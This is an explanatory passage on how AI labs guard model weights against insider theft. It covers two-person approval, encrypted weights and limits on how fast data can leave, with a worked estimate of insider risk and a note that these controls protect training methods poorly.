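Some controls interfere very little with researchers' work. A lab can require two people to approve any copy of the weights. It can keep the weights encrypted except inside the chips that run the model, so that an engineer can use the model without being able to read its weights. It can also limit how fast data leaves the system, which Anthropic said in May 2025 that it does. If a model takes up two terabytes and only ten gigabytes a day can leave, a thief needs 200 days to get it out. OpenAI lists hardware-backed security and cryptographic safeguards among its protections.

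Suppose 100 people can each copy the weights alone, and each has a one in 2,000 chance of being willing to do so in a given year, the rate used earlier. The chance that at least one is willing is about 4.9%. Vetting that halved each person's risk would reduce this to about 2.5%. If two willing people had to act together, the chance that the group contained at least two would be about 0.12%, even without vetting. The real gain from requiring two people would be smaller, because a thief might trick a busy colleague into approving a copy, and an intelligence service might recruit two people on purpose. The administrators who run the approval system could also bypass it, so they belong among the few who get full vetting.

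These controls do much less for training methods, because a two-page summary of a new technique passes through any limit on data.
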